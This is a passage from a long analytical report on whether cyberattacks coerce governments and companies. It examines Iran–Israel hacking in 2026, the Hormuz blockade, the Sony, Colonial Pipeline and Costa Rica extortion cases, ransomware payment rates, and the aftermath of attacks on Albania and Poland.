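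That same month Handala claimed it had hacked California Water Service and could have cut off the water. The files it published showed access to billing data and to a positioning system that field crews use. They did not show control over the water supply, and the company's preliminary investigation found no disruption.

### The British generator

A small British power plant went offline for four days in July 2026. The Telegraph, citing unnamed sources, reported in August that Iranian hackers were responsible, but the Iranian link is unconfirmed. *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (Zorz, 2026) quotes Michael Shanks, the energy minister, confirming a cyber incident at a "small-scale energy generator", but he does not mention Iran in the quoted remarks.

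The plant was out of action far longer than the Ukrainian substations that hackers switched off in 2015 and 2016, but the attack had no noticeable effect on Britain's electricity supply. A grid can usually do without one small generator, whereas disabling a substation cuts off its customers at once. Ynet's *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days* (2026) reports that officials said the wider grid had not been in danger. James Griffiths, a former adviser to Britain's signals intelligence agency, thought four days might be a quick recovery, depending on how badly the attackers had hit the plant.

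There is no public record of a demand, and the government responded by briefing energy companies and giving them security advice. If Iran wanted to punish Britain for some policy, few Britons could have known until a newspaper reported it a month later.

A coordinated cyberattack hit more than 30 community water utilities in the United States at about the same time. Zorz mentions it alongside the British incident and the April warning, but does not say who carried it out.

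### A threat and a rumour

The threat with the clearest condition in the exchange came in leaflets that residents of Tel Aviv found on 9 November 2026. The leaflets threatened Israel's power plants, refineries and desalination plants if its leaders were to "attack the energy infrastructure of the Resistance Front", meaning Iran and its allies. The Jerusalem Post's *Handala hacktivist group threatens Israel's water, power sites* reported that police had linked the message to Handala and were investigating how the leaflets got there.

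This was an attempt at deterrence, and it was clear what Israel was being warned not to do. But the leaflets threatened to destroy every power plant, and Handala has never shown that it can destroy one. If Israel does leave Iran's energy sites alone, it may be because it worries more about Iranian missiles or American objections than about hackers.

Seventeen days later, the power failed in towns from northern Israel to Beersheba in the south. The Times of India reported a cyberattack and asked in its headline whether Iran had hit the grid. Industrial Cyber Brief relayed the report in *Report claims cyberattack caused blackout across several Israeli cities* (2026). The claim is unconfirmed and probably wrong. Israel's electricity company said a short circuit had stopped a generating unit, and the system had then automatically cut off some customers to protect the rest. The Israeli news site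 Mako carried the same explanation that evening.

Perl (2026) reports in Israelinfo's *Блэкаут в Израиле* that power was back within about 20 minutes and that no official had linked the outage to hackers. Perl adds that a similar rumour spread after a power failure in October 2020, until Israel's cyber directorate confirmed there had been no attack.

A false rumour can still help Handala by making its threats look credible, and it might frighten people without any hacking. But Israel's leaders could ask the electricity company what had happened, and a short circuit gave them no reason to make concessions.

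Iranians had longer power cuts that month. The Israeli news site Walla reported that war damage to gas facilities had led Iran's electricity company to announce nationwide cuts of up to two hours a day. No cyberattack in the long exchange between the two countries is known to have caused anything similar.

### What Iran gained from the Strait of Hormuz

None of these cyberattacks is known to have changed the other side's policy. Iran did not abandon its allies or its nuclear programme in response to cyberattacks that caused queues at petrol stations, and neither Israel nor the United States stopped fighting because of Handala's attacks. CSIS suggests that Iran hopes to hurt citizens who are tired of an unpopular war so that they will press their leaders to withdraw, but Iran had a much more effective way of doing this than hacking.

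When the war began, Iran largely blocked shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. The International Energy Agency called this the largest supply disruption in the history of the oil market. In April the United States responded with a naval blockade of Iran.

Under a deal in June, Iran would reopen the Strait of Hormuz and be able to sell its oil freely, according to Gambrell and Miller in *Iran ‘will reopen Strait of Hormuz and can sell oil freely’*. The Straits Times reported in *US-Iran deal takes effect, questions remain* (2026) that the United States lifted its blockade on 18 June and tankers began to pass.

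Allowing Iran to sell oil freely counts as a concession, because American sanctions had restricted those sales since 2018. Lifting the blockade is weaker evidence, since Washington had imposed it only after Iran closed the strait. The closure was probably not the only reason for the deal, because the war was costly in other ways. But it seems very unlikely that Washington would have offered the same terms if Iran had not disrupted the oil trade, and no cyberattack in this section achieved a comparable result.

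Iran could not keep what it had won. Fighting resumed on 8 July, and the United States imposed a second blockade a few days later. President Donald Trump then halted a bombing campaign after two weeks, while Iran said it still controlled the strait and was not seeking new talks (Al-Monitor, *Oil falls 9.5% in steepest drop in months*, 2026). By 20 August the deal had expired and Iran's oil exports had fallen 97 percent from their peak after the June agreement, according to Gnana's *Oil surges nearly 3 per cent as US tightens pressure on Iran* (2026).

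Other governments nevertheless kept bargaining with Iran because of the strait. Elwelly and Alashray (2026) reported in *Iran war diplomacy turns toward reopening Strait of Hormuz* that a Qatari envoy persuaded Tehran in late August to list its conditions for restoring normal traffic. Iran was also negotiating with Oman over a framework that would give it a greater role in managing the strait (Al-Monitor, *Iran-Oman Hormuz route talks near 'completion'*, 2026).

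Oil prices fell at the start of November on hopes of a new agreement, though Trump kept the option of further strikes, according to Euronews' *Oil falls on Hormuz deal hopes* (2026). On 1 December he said that Washington no longer saw a need for an agreement. Brent crude, the international benchmark, rose almost 5 percent that day to $94.79 a barrel (EconoTimes' *Brent Settles at $94.79 as Hormuz Shipping Risks Lift Oil Prices* (2026)).

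Blocking the strait gave Iran better leverage than hacking. Everyone knew who was blocking it, and Iran could keep up the pressure for months. Iran could also offer real relief by stopping, which attackers who use wipers cannot do.

### A substitute for open war?

A more favourable view is that these exchanges let governments hit back without starting a war. On this view, it matters little that nobody changed policy, because the attacks satisfied a need to respond while killing few people or none.

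The best example is from June 2019, when Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. Trump called off air strikes at the last minute. American officials told The New York Times that the military had instead attacked Iranian computers, including a database that the Revolutionary Guards used to plan attacks on oil tankers. Iran did not respond with a major attack on American forces, and the crisis passed. But if Iran was behind the attack on Abqaiq three months later, as the American government says, the cyberattack did not make Iran back down for long.

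The 2020 exchange of cyberattacks on water systems and the port also stayed limited. Both governments could avoid admitting what they had done, and neither had deaths from the attacks to avenge. But the cyberattacks added to the violence between the two countries at least as much as they replaced it. A fire broke out at Natanz that July, and in November gunfire killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, Iran's leading nuclear scientist. Iran blamed Israel for both.

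Alternatively, the exchanges may have stayed small because neither side wanted a war at the time. In that case, cyberattacks were convenient, but without them both governments would have found another limited way to respond.

Years of trading cyberattacks did not prevent the wars of 2025 and 2026, so countries cannot rely on such attacks to keep a conflict from becoming a war. In 2026, hackers helped prepare the way for aircraft. CSIS judges that missiles and bombs are quicker and easier for Iran to use than hacking, much as Russia found in Ukraine.

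The wars also do not show that cyberattacks lead to escalation, and there is no sign that a cyberattack started either one. In June 2026 the interim deal took effect four days after the first attack on Iran's banks and was still in force after the second. Iran may have been unsure who was responsible, or decided that failed card payments were not worth losing the right to sell oil.

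## Companies and governments under extortion: Sony, Colonial Pipeline and Costa Rica

The hackers who attacked Ukraine, Iran and Israel seldom told their victims how to make the attacks stop. Extortionists have to say what they want, because their victims cannot comply otherwise. In 2014 hackers told Sony Pictures to drop a film. Criminal gangs demanded money from the American company Colonial Pipeline in 2021 and from the government of Costa Rica in 2022. Sony complied for six days, Colonial paid by the next day, and Costa Rica refused.

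### Sony Pictures, 2014

Scholars keep returning to the Sony case, although a film studio is not infrastructure, because a government apparently made a political demand through hackers and got part of what it wanted. *The Interview* is a comedy about two Americans whom the CIA recruits to kill North Korea's leader, Kim Jong-un. In June 2014 North Korea's ambassador to the United Nations called the film's distribution "an act of war". The head of Sony's Japanese parent company was also uneasy. DeSimone and Horton (2017) report in *Sony's Nightmare Before Christmas* that the studio edited the film at his suggestion, which delayed its release from October to Christmas Day.

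On 24 November a group calling itself the Guardians of Peace wiped about 3,000 of the studio's computers and hundreds of its servers. Over the following weeks it published unreleased films, employees' medical records and embarrassing emails. Staff went back to old BlackBerry phones and paper cheques. At first it was unclear what the hackers wanted. An email sent to executives three days before the attack, signed with a different name, had asked for money, and the first messages after it did not mention the film. In December the hackers told Sony not to release the film.

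Sony kept to its plans until 16 December, when the hackers threatened cinemas that showed the film and told people to "remember the 11th of September 2001". The Department of Homeland Security said the threat was unfounded, but the five largest cinema chains in North America dropped the film within a day. Sony cancelled the release on 17 December.

Two days later the FBI blamed North Korea. Its statement, the Department of Justice's *Update in Sony Investigation*, said the attack's destructiveness and "coercive nature" set it apart from other intrusions. President Obama publicly criticised Sony for giving in, and on 23 December the studio changed its mind. Google and Microsoft offered the film online from 24 December, and about 300 independent cinemas showed it on Christmas Day without being attacked.

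The United States imposed new sanctions on North Korea on 2 January 2015. They were unlikely to have much effect, since the country had been under American sanctions for six decades. North Korea's internet had failed for eight hours on 22 December 2014, but DeSimone and Horton found the evidence of American involvement inconclusive. The network was fragile and often failed on its own.

### How much North Korea gained

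On the day Sony cancelled the release, *This Comedy Writes its Own Sequel as Tragedy* (2014), a commentary published by the University of California San Diego, described the affair as the "first major and successful use of cyber" to change someone's behaviour in public. It also said the breach had prompted Sony to alter the film, but DeSimone and Horton's chronology puts the edits before the attack. North Korea's open protests and the parent company's worries probably explain the edits better.

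*On Cyber Coercion* (Sharp, 2017) counts the Sony operation as a partial success even though the film came out. Sharp argues that hacking coerces by harming the target and destabilising its leaders until holding out is worse than giving in. In his account, the operation changed the film's release, reduced its audience, did $80 million of damage and led a top executive to step down, while the only penalty for North Korea was a set of mostly symbolic sanctions.

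The claim that the audience was smaller is doubtful. Sharp estimates the holiday weekend audience at about 3 million, two thirds of them online, compared with 3.6 million for a normal release. But the online figure counts rentals and purchases rather than viewers. If a third of those customers watched with one other person, the difference disappears.

The attack did real damage, though $80 million is a high estimate. Sony reported losses of $41 million, mostly for investigation and repairs. The rest seems to be an estimated $30 million loss on the film and a settlement with employees worth up to $8 million. North Korea had not asked for these losses or for the executive's departure, so they are harm rather than concessions.

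North Korea won a six-day cancellation and a much smaller cinema release, but it failed to suppress the film. Smugglers brought pirated copies into North Korea within two days of the online release.

It is also unclear how much the hacking influenced Sony's decision. Sony cancelled nothing during three weeks of wiped computers and leaked emails, then gave way within a day of a threat of violence. The cinema chains had not been hacked, but they feared an attack on their customers. Families were already suing one chain, Cinemark, over a mass shooting at a Colorado cinema in 2012. The hack probably made the anonymous threat more frightening, but such a threat might have kept audiences away without it.

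Sharp's case is stronger for the companies that could have shown the film online. According to DeSimone and Horton, many cable, satellite and internet companies turned it down because they were afraid of becoming targets. They had seen what the hackers did to Sony, and they had little to gain from one comedy. Another studio, New Regency, cancelled a thriller about North Korea that same week. Hacking at least partly deterred these companies, even though it did not deter Sony.

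Sharp answers the objection that Sony was only "a puny non-state actor" by arguing that a strong state could use the same methods against a weaker one. But Sony could give in by dropping a film, whereas a government might have to give up territory, an alliance or a weapons programme. Whyte (2016) also studied the Sony case in *Ending cyber coercion* and thinks digital tools have only limited potential to compel anyone in world politics.

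### Colonial Pipeline, 2021

Colonial Pipeline carries petrol, diesel and jet fuel from the Gulf Coast to New York Harbor and supplies about 45 percent of the fuel used on the American East Coast. Just before 5 a.m. on 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on an office computer. By 6:10 staff had shut down all 5,500 miles of pipeline.

The company itself shut down the pipeline. Its chief executive, Joseph Blount, said in *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (2021) that staff wanted to keep the malware from spreading to the operational technology, if it had not already. He told senators that even a 1 percent chance of this justified the shutdown. By then, investigators had found no sign that the attackers had reached those systems. CNN, citing unnamed sources, reported that the company had also worried about being unable to bill its customers. Both explanations may be true, and under either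 one, an attack on office computers was enough to stop a pipeline.

The attackers were DarkSide, a criminal group believed to operate from Russia. It wanted money and made no political demand. After news coverage of the shortages, it described itself as apolitical and said it had not meant to cause problems for society. Besides locking computers, it had copied nearly 100 gigabytes of data, which it could threaten to publish.

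Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and nearly 16,000 petrol stations ran out, according to a senator quoted in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022). Blount told the same hearing that people had fought in queues and filled garbage bags with petrol. The federal government declared an emergency in 17 states, according to Kramer Levin's *DOJ Seizes Millions in Ransom Paid to Colonial Pipeline Hackers*.

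On the first evening, Blount decided to negotiate, and on 8 May the company paid 75 bitcoin, then worth about $4.4 million. He knew the FBI discouraged ransom payments, but he was unsure how much of the network the attackers had damaged and wanted every tool that might bring the pipeline back sooner. He also kept the payment as quiet as he could, partly to deny the gang publicity.

It is unclear how much time paying the ransom saved. The pipeline restarted on the evening of 12 May, four days after the payment. Blount said the gang's decryption keys had helped but were "not perfect". The company also had good backups, though checking them took days. A month after the attack, it was still restoring seven finance systems.

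The attack did, however, work as coercion. DarkSide made an explicit demand, did serious harm and received the 75 bitcoin it asked for, which Colonial almost certainly would not have paid without the attack. No state got such a clear result from its cyberattacks on Ukraine, Iran or Israel.

On 7 June the Department of Justice announced that it had seized 63.7 of the 75 bitcoin paid to DarkSide, after tracing them to an address for which the FBI had the private key, a kind of password. That was 85 percent of the bitcoin but only about half of the original dollar value, because the price had fallen. Robinson says in *US Authorities Seize the Affiliate's Share of the DarkSide Ransom* that the seized coins were most of the share belonging to the affiliate, the partner who carries out an attack with the gang's software.

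The loss was small for a group that had taken more than $90 million since October 2020, by Robinson's count. The attention probably did it more harm. DarkSide soon announced its "retirement", citing its financial success and pressure from American law enforcement, though American agencies later described another gang, BlackMatter, as a possible rebranding of it. The shortages brought DarkSide a great deal of trouble and no extra money, whereas a state that wanted to put pressure on Washington would have seen them as the purpose of the attack.

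### The rules that followed

Before the attack, pipeline companies could largely decide how to protect their computers. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees pipeline security as well as airport security, had offered Colonial a voluntary review. Blount said the company had put it off because of the pandemic and an office move. He doubted that the review would have found the old remote-access account, protected only by a password, that the intruders used to get in.

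Later that May, the TSA issued its first mandatory directive, which the Department of Homeland Security's *Ratification of Security Directives* (2024) describes as a response to the Colonial incident. According to a later version from the TSA, pipeline operators had to report cyber incidents, name a coordinator reachable at any hour, and compare their defences with the agency's recommendations. A second directive in July required specific protective measures, a response plan and a yearly design review by outsiders, according to the Federal Register. The agency has renewed both directives several times. In January 2026, operators that it considered critical still had to submit security plans for approval, according to PolicyRisk (2026).

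Congress also passed a law in 2022 that covers all critical infrastructure. The planned rule would require operators to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). The rule was still pending on 28 September 2026, when Poireault (2026) reported in *US* that important details remained uncertain.

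These rules strengthen defenses rather than concede anything to the attackers. They make later attacks on pipelines more difficult, and the reporting requirement would make it harder to pay a ransom without the government's knowledge.

### Costa Rica, 2022

In April 2022 a Russian-speaking gang called Conti broke into Costa Rica's finance ministry, locked its data and demanded $10 million. The ministry lost the systems it used to collect taxes and clear goods through customs. President Carlos Alvarado, who had three weeks left in office, said the state would not pay. Conti began publishing the stolen data and attacked other public bodies.

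His successor, Rodrigo Chaves, declared a national emergency on 8 May, his first day as president. Conti doubled its demand to $20 million and threatened to destroy the decryption keys. It urged Costa Ricans to take to the streets and press their government to pay, and said it was determined to overthrow the government with a cyberattack. Chaves said the country was at war and that the attacks had affected 27 institutions.

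The attack forced traders to clear goods with paper forms until the customs system came back in June. Many public employees received the wrong pay or none, and teachers protested. Business groups estimated their losses at around $30 million a day. That figure probably includes trade that was only delayed, but if it is roughly right, Conti's original demand equaled a few hours of losses.

On 31 May another gang, Hive, attacked the public health service and demanded $5 million in bitcoin. The service shut down its digital patient records, doctors wrote notes by hand, and hospitals postponed tens of thousands of appointments. Some researchers suspected that Conti members were working with Hive. Costa Rica did not pay Hive either.

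Conti's demand for money was clear, and refusing it was painful, but the government did not move toward paying. Although teachers protested over their salaries, there is no sign of a popular movement to pay the gang, let alone to remove a president who had just taken office.

The call for revolution may not have been serious. The security firm AdvIntel, which followed Conti's internal discussions, concluded that the gang was already breaking up and had attacked Costa Rica largely for publicity. It reported that the ransom members discussed among themselves was far below $1 million. Conti had publicly sided with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, and many victims then stopped paying because they feared violating sanctions. The gang shut down much of its infrastructure on 19 May, days after doubling its demand.

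If AdvIntel was right, Costa Rica is weaker evidence that governments can resist extortion, because the gang may not have been trying very hard to get paid. By early May it had also published nearly all the stolen data, so it could no longer demand money to keep the data private. It could offer only the decryption keys, and Colonial's experience suggests that these would not have restored the ministry's systems quickly.

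Foreign help made it easier for Costa Rica to refuse to pay. Spain supplied anti-ransomware software, and the United States offered up to $10 million for information about Conti's leaders. In March 2023 the United States announced $25 million in cybersecurity aid for Costa Rica, more than Conti's highest demand. This money came too late to influence that decision, but it may encourage other small countries to expect support if they refuse.

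### How many victims pay

Most victims now refuse to pay. Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to ransomware, reported that 85 percent of its cases ended in payment in early 2019 but only 23 percent in the third quarter of 2025. When hackers had only stolen data and had not locked any computers, 19 percent of victims paid.

In a 2025 survey by the security company Sophos, about half of the organisations whose data had been encrypted said they had paid to get it back, a much higher share than Coveware found. The results differ partly because they cover different victims. Sophos left out those who had stopped an attack before it locked their data, whereas Coveware counts a broader range of incidents. Coveware's clients have also hired specialists, who may talk them out of paying.

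Public bodies are sometimes as likely as firms to pay a ransom. In Sophos' 2022 survey, about a third of state and local governments with encrypted data had paid, compared with almost half of all victims. By 2024 the shares were nearly the same, at a little over half. Riviera Beach, a small city in Florida, agreed to pay about $600,000 in 2019. Baltimore refused a ransom demand of about $76,000 that year and estimated the cost of the attack at $18 million.

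National governments are under more pressure to refuse, and few are known to have paid. The US states of North Carolina and Florida forbid public bodies to pay ransoms, and in July 2025 the British government proposed a similar ban that would also cover operators of critical infrastructure. The difference between companies and governments is clearest at the national level, though even there the evidence is limited to a small number of public cases.

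### Why companies yield more often

A ransom is usually small compared with the loss it might prevent. Colonial's ransom was less than 1 percent of the $670 million in dividends it paid its owners in 2018. But cost alone cannot explain who pays, since Baltimore and Costa Rica refused demands that were a tiny fraction of their losses.

Secrecy helps explain the difference. A company can treat a ransom as a business expense and may never have to tell the public. Blount had to defend his decision before Congress only because the fuel shortage had made the attack famous. A president who pays criminals with public money will probably have to justify it to voters, and the payment may encourage attacks on every other ministry.

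A ransom can also buy a decryption key, which the victim can test on a few files before paying. A promise to delete stolen data is harder to check, which may be why Coveware's clients pay less often when attackers have stolen data without encrypting it.

Ransomware gangs also have a reputation to keep. A gang that takes the money and withholds the key will find it harder to persuade its next victim to pay, and DarkSide had a business worth tens of millions of dollars to protect. This safeguard fails when a gang is about to shut down. In 2024 Change Healthcare, an American company that processes medical payments, paid $22 million to a gang that then disappeared without giving its affiliate a share. The affiliate still had the data, and another group used it to demand money again. Costa Rica would have run a similar risk if it had paid Conti, which was in its last weeks.

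### From ransom to political demands

Some of the tactics that make ransomware effective would also help a state with a political aim. The state could say exactly what it wants, set a deadline, demand a concession that would hurt the victim less than the disruption, and choose an attack it can reverse. Sandworm did none of this in Ukraine. NotPetya looked like ransomware, but its makers had no key that could decrypt victims' files.

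Other advantages of criminal extortion are harder for states to copy. A government can seldom change its foreign policy in secret, and it may lose an election or an ally by doing so. It also cannot test the attacker's promise in advance, as a ransomware victim can by asking the attacker to decrypt a few files. A hostile state's promise to stop is harder to believe because the state can return with a new demand next year and does not depend on a steady supply of paying victims.

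South Korea faced a political demand of this kind in December 2014, the month after the attack on Sony. The Cipher Brief reports that hackers calling themselves an anti-nuclear group told the country to shut down three reactors by Christmas. They threatened to publish 100,000 pages of documents and cause "secondary destruction", and at one point also asked for $10 billion. For a week they released blueprints and employees' details. The state-owned operator kept the reactors running, and the threatened destruction did not happen. South Korean investigators later blamed North Korea.

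The hackers' demand was as clear as the one to Sony, and the possible harm was far worse. But closing three reactors would have deprived South Korea of a lot of electricity, and everyone would have known why. The operator also had reason to doubt the threat, because the hackers had shown they held stolen documents but not that they could damage a reactor.

A political demand would most resemble a ransom if it were small and the target could meet it quietly, for example by releasing a prisoner or dropping an investigation. Both sides would then have reason to hide the deal. No such deal is publicly known, but outsiders are also most likely to miss this kind of concession.

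## What Albania and Poland did after naming their attackers

Iran wants Albania to stop sheltering an exiled Iranian opposition group, and hackers linked to Iran have attacked Albanian institutions over it since 2022. Few governments have been hacked over a political demand that outsiders can identify so easily. Poland received no demand when hackers attacked its energy system in December 2025. Both countries publicly blamed a foreign state, and allies responded with sanctions.

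### Albania, 2022

The exiles belong to the Mujahedin-e Khalq (MEK), which fell out with Iran's new rulers after the 1979 revolution. *Why Albania is Europe's biggest Iran hawk* (Nuttall, 2026) says that the group later sided with Iraq in its war against Iran and has little apparent support among Iranians. Starting in 2014, about 3,000 members moved to Albania at the United States' request, and they live in a camp near the port of Durrës. Tehran calls them terrorists. Before the first cyberattack, Albania had expelled several Iranian diplomats over alleged threats to the exiles.

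The hackers broke in about 14 months before they did any visible damage and copied government emails in the meantime, according to CISA's *Iranian State Actors Conduct Cyber Operations Against the Government of Albania* (2022). In July 2022 they used ransomware and a wiper to take government websites and services offline. Albania provided about 95 percent of its public services online, from utility bills to driving licences, Emerging Europe reports. A group calling itself Homeland Justice claimed the attack and later published emails belonging to the prime minister, Edi Rama, and several ministers.

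Albania hired Microsoft and Mandiant to investigate, and American agencies ran their own inquiry. All of them blamed Iranian state hackers, according to the Middle East Institute. Mandiant's experts thought Iran was punishing Albania for sheltering the MEK. But Microsoft thought Iran was probably retaliating for cyberattacks that it believed Israel and the MEK had carried out, SecurityWeek reported. Albania could satisfy Iran only by getting rid of the MEK if Mandiant was right, but stopping the group from hacking might have been enough if Microsoft was.

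Rama cut diplomatic relations with Iran on 7 September 2022 and gave embassy staff 24 hours to leave. No country had cut relations over a cyberattack before, according to The Iran Primer's *Albania Cuts Ties with Iran Over Cyberattack*. Iran denied involvement and complained that Albania was hosting a "terrorist cult". Rama also considered invoking Article 5 of the NATO treaty, under which the allies treat an attack on one member as an attack on all, but decided against it.

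Hackers struck Albania again on 9 September. Grey Dynamics reports that they hit police systems and a database of travellers. Rama blamed "the same aggressors", according to the Middle East Policy Council's *Iranian Cyber-Attacks on Albania*.

The American and British governments blamed Iran, and Washington promised long-term help with repairs, according to Industrial Cyber's *US, UK condemn Iranian state-linked hackers for cyber attacks*. The United States also imposed sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry and its minister, Esmail Khatib. It had first sanctioned the ministry in 2012, so the new measures probably changed little.

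Homeland Justice kept attacking Albania. In June 2025 it knocked out Tirana's online registration for nurseries and kindergartens days before the deadline. Tirana Times' *Iran Hacks Tirana Municipality in Retaliation Over MEK* (2025) quotes the group as writing, "We warned you to expel the terrorists from your territory." Alfapress' *Embassy alarm about Iranian attacks/ Rama government denies US* reports that the group claimed attacks on Albania's parliament and post office early in the 2026 war and again gave the MEK as the reason.

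### Was the 2023 raid a delayed concession?

Albania let the MEK stay but became stricter with the group. On 20 June 2023, eleven months after the first attack, police raided the group's camp. Prosecutors suspected the exiles of preparing cyberattacks against other countries, and a court had issued a search warrant. According to Tirana Times' *Albanian police raid Iranian exiles’ compound in cyberattacks investigation* (2023), officers seized 96 computers and 49 laptops while some residents tried to burn documents. At least 21 residents and 15 officers were hurt. An elderly resident died, but the police denied responsibility.

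Officers then stood guard at the gate, checked vehicles and wrote down who left and why. Rama said the exiles had repeatedly broken the agreement under which Albania took them in. "Albania has no intention of being at war with the Iranian regime," he told Der Spiegel, as quoted in Tirana Times' *Albania keeps up pressure on MEK* (2023). He added that the exiles had every right to fight for their freedom but would have to leave Albania to do it.

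This moved Albania closer to what Iran wanted, particularly if Microsoft was right about the motive. By stopping the MEK from hacking Iran, Albania would have removed the grievance Microsoft described without expelling anyone. Rama also sounded like he wanted Iran to leave his country alone.

Iran presented the raid as a gain. Early that July, an Iranian official claimed that some of the seized hard drives had arrived in Iran, according to Fox News' *Albanian police clash with Iranian dissidents*. Handing them over would have been a substantial concession by Albania, but the claim is unconfirmed, and Iran had an obvious interest in frightening the exiles. Even if Iran did get the data, an informer or a thief could have supplied it.

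Albania had other reasons to act. The exiles had promised to stay out of politics when they arrived, and Albanian law forbids hacking whoever the victim is. The United States, which had asked Albania to take them in, supported the search and said it had "serious concerns about the MEK as an organization". Prosecutors who specialise in corruption and organised crime, not Rama's office, ran the investigation, and they might have searched the camp even without the attacks of 2022. But those attacks gave the government a good reason to care what the exiles did with their computers.

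An earlier and less noticed candidate came a week after the first attack, when the MEK postponed a large international conference at the camp on the Albanian government's advice. But officials were worried about terrorism, and Albanian police had reported foiling plots against the group as early as 2019. As with Sony, the threat of violence probably mattered more than the hacking.

If the raid was a concession, it did not satisfy Iran's hackers. Two years later, Homeland Justice complained that Albania had "welcomed" the exiles "as legitimate refugees". Rama has called their protection non-negotiable while repeating that they must not engage in politics, according to Albanian Times' *Rama defends Albania’s stance on MEK camp amid cyber attacks from Iran*.

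Albania moved further from Iran on larger questions. In February 2026 Rama endorsed the American and Israeli strikes on Iran, citing its "cyber aggressions" against his country. In June he told Tehran that Albania does not abandon people who seek shelter from persecution, 24 Orë reported in *Rama i përgjigjet Iranit* (2026). Two days later Albania and 23 other countries issued the *Joint statement on Iranian State Threats and HAYI-claimed attacks* (French Foreign Ministry, 2026), which condemned Iranian plots against dissidents.

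The raid was therefore at most a small concession, and Albania had its own reasons for it. An Albanian offer to Tehran to restrain the MEK in return for an end to the attacks would be much stronger evidence of a concession, but no such offer is publicly known.

### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, in snow and freezing weather, hackers attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a plant that supplies heat to almost 500,000 customers. CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency team, compared the attacks to arson in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* because the hackers' only aim was destruction.

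At the wind and solar farms, the hackers damaged equipment that grid companies use to monitor and control the sites remotely, but the sites kept generating electricity. CERT Polska thinks the hackers had enough access to interrupt generation, but that the national power system would have stayed stable even if all 30 sites had stopped. At the large heat and power plant, security software blocked the wiper. Investigators found signs of intruders there from as early as March 2025 but could not confirm that they were the same hackers.

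The hackers had more success at a smaller heat and power plant, which supplies 50,000 residents. They stopped its steam turbine and a water treatment system, but staff reacted quickly and nobody lost heat. The public learned of this only in August 2026, from CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026). In January, officials had mentioned attacks on two heat and power plants but said there had been no blackout "or other negative consequences", according to the Polish government's *Poland Stops Cyberattacks on Energy Infrastructure* (2026).

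Accounts differ on how close Poland came to a blackout. The British government estimated that the attack could have cut off power to about 500,000 people, and *Spies, Malware, and Blackouts* (Koroleva, 2026) describes an attempted "catastrophic shutdown" of the grid. CERT Polska's analysis makes a national collapse look very unlikely. A local power cut on the scale Britain described is harder to rule out, because the large plant produces electricity as well as heat. But the British figure is suspiciously close to the number of that plant's heating customers.

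### The GRU or the FSB

Security researchers and governments disagreed about which Russian agency was responsible. ESET attributed one of the wipers, with medium confidence, to Sandworm, the GRU group behind the Ukrainian blackouts. Dragos also disagreed with CERT Polska's attribution, according to The Hacker News (2026).

CERT Polska instead pointed to a group that researchers call Static Tundra or Berserk Bear, which analysts link to Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. Its main evidence was that the attackers' network of hijacked servers and routers largely matched the one Static Tundra was known to use. The wiper resembled Sandworm's earlier tools too weakly to show who was responsible, and CERT Polska thought a language model had probably written much of another wiper, so its code couldn't help identify who made it. This was the first destructive attack that anyone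 had publicly attributed to Static Tundra, whereas Sandworm had a long record of them.

On 13 July 2026 Britain and the European Union formally blamed Centre 16. They had access to secret intelligence, so their conclusion deserves some weight, but the public cannot check it. ESET and the governments could both be partly right. ComplexDiscovery's *UK and EU coordinate first simultaneous cyber sanctions* reports that ESET had not seen how the attackers got in and thought another group might have done that part. CERT Polska could not rule out that Sandworm took part.

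The disagreement matters less for coercion than it would in a criminal trial, because both agencies answer to the Kremlin. In January, Prime Minister Donald Tusk was already blaming groups tied to the Russian services. Poland knew which government it would have to satisfy, but no one had told it how to do so.

### Did Poland change its policy on Ukraine?

Russia's most likely grievance was Poland's support for Ukraine. Poland takes in Ukrainian refugees, sends weapons and lets its allies move supplies across its territory. It could make concessions on any of these, but the hackers gave no sign of which would prevent another attack.

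Polish officials did not publicly suggest making any. Tusk promised a law with stricter security requirements for companies, including rules for operational technology. In July the Polish government's *Statement on Russian malicious activities in cyberspace* (2026) welcomed the sanctions and promised stronger defences. Neither announcement mentioned Ukraine.

This does not prove that Polish support stayed the same. If support did weaken in 2026, the attack would be only one of several possible causes. Poles were already arguing about the cost of helping Ukraine, and President Karol Nawrocki had vetoed a bill on aid to Ukrainian refugees in August 2025, four months before the attack. The attack failed, and most Poles heard about it only from their government, so it seems unlikely to have added much to that argument.

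### The sanctions of July 2026

Britain and the EU announced their sanctions on the same day they blamed Centre 16. It was the first time they had used their cyber sanctions at the same time. The EU listed nine people and four organisations, imposing asset freezes and travel bans, and Britain listed 24 people and organisations. NATO and Poland issued supporting statements, as did Albania's Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs, which recalled the attacks on Albania.

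The sanctions had little to do with the attack on Poland. Koroleva notes that Centre 16 was not on the EU's new list. The EU listed a senior GRU officer, a company tied to the GRU, firms accused of renting servers to criminals, and developers of malware including Conti, whose gang had extorted Costa Rica. Ten of the British listings concerned Rybar, a Russian media operation. Neither Koroleva nor ComplexDiscovery says that anyone on the lists took part in the Polish attack.

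The governments may have wanted to disrupt the wider network of criminals and companies that Russian intelligence relies on. That aim is sensible, but it may have left the officers who planned the attack on Poland with no personal penalty beyond the exposure of their unit.

### Which responses cost the attackers anything

Albania's break with Iran was the closest either country came to open retaliation. It hurt Tehran somewhat, by closing its embassy in the country where the exiles lived, but it did not deter the hackers, who returned two days later. Poland had fewer diplomatic ties left to cut, because it had ordered Russia's last consulate in the country to close in November 2025, after sabotage on a railway line. Neither country is publicly known to have hacked its attacker in return.

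Sanctions probably hurt criminals more than intelligence officers. A GRU general can do without a London bank account, but someone who sells malware needs customers and a way to get paid. ComplexDiscovery points out that Britain can fine a company for paying a sanctioned person even if the company did not know who was receiving the money. This gives victims another reason to refuse to pay a ransom, as many of Conti's victims did in 2022.

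Sanctions on the people behind Lumma Stealer, a criminal malware service, may indirectly affect Russian intelligence. The British government said that Russian services had used passwords stolen with Lumma for espionage. The sanctions could make such passwords harder to buy, though another seller may take Lumma's place.

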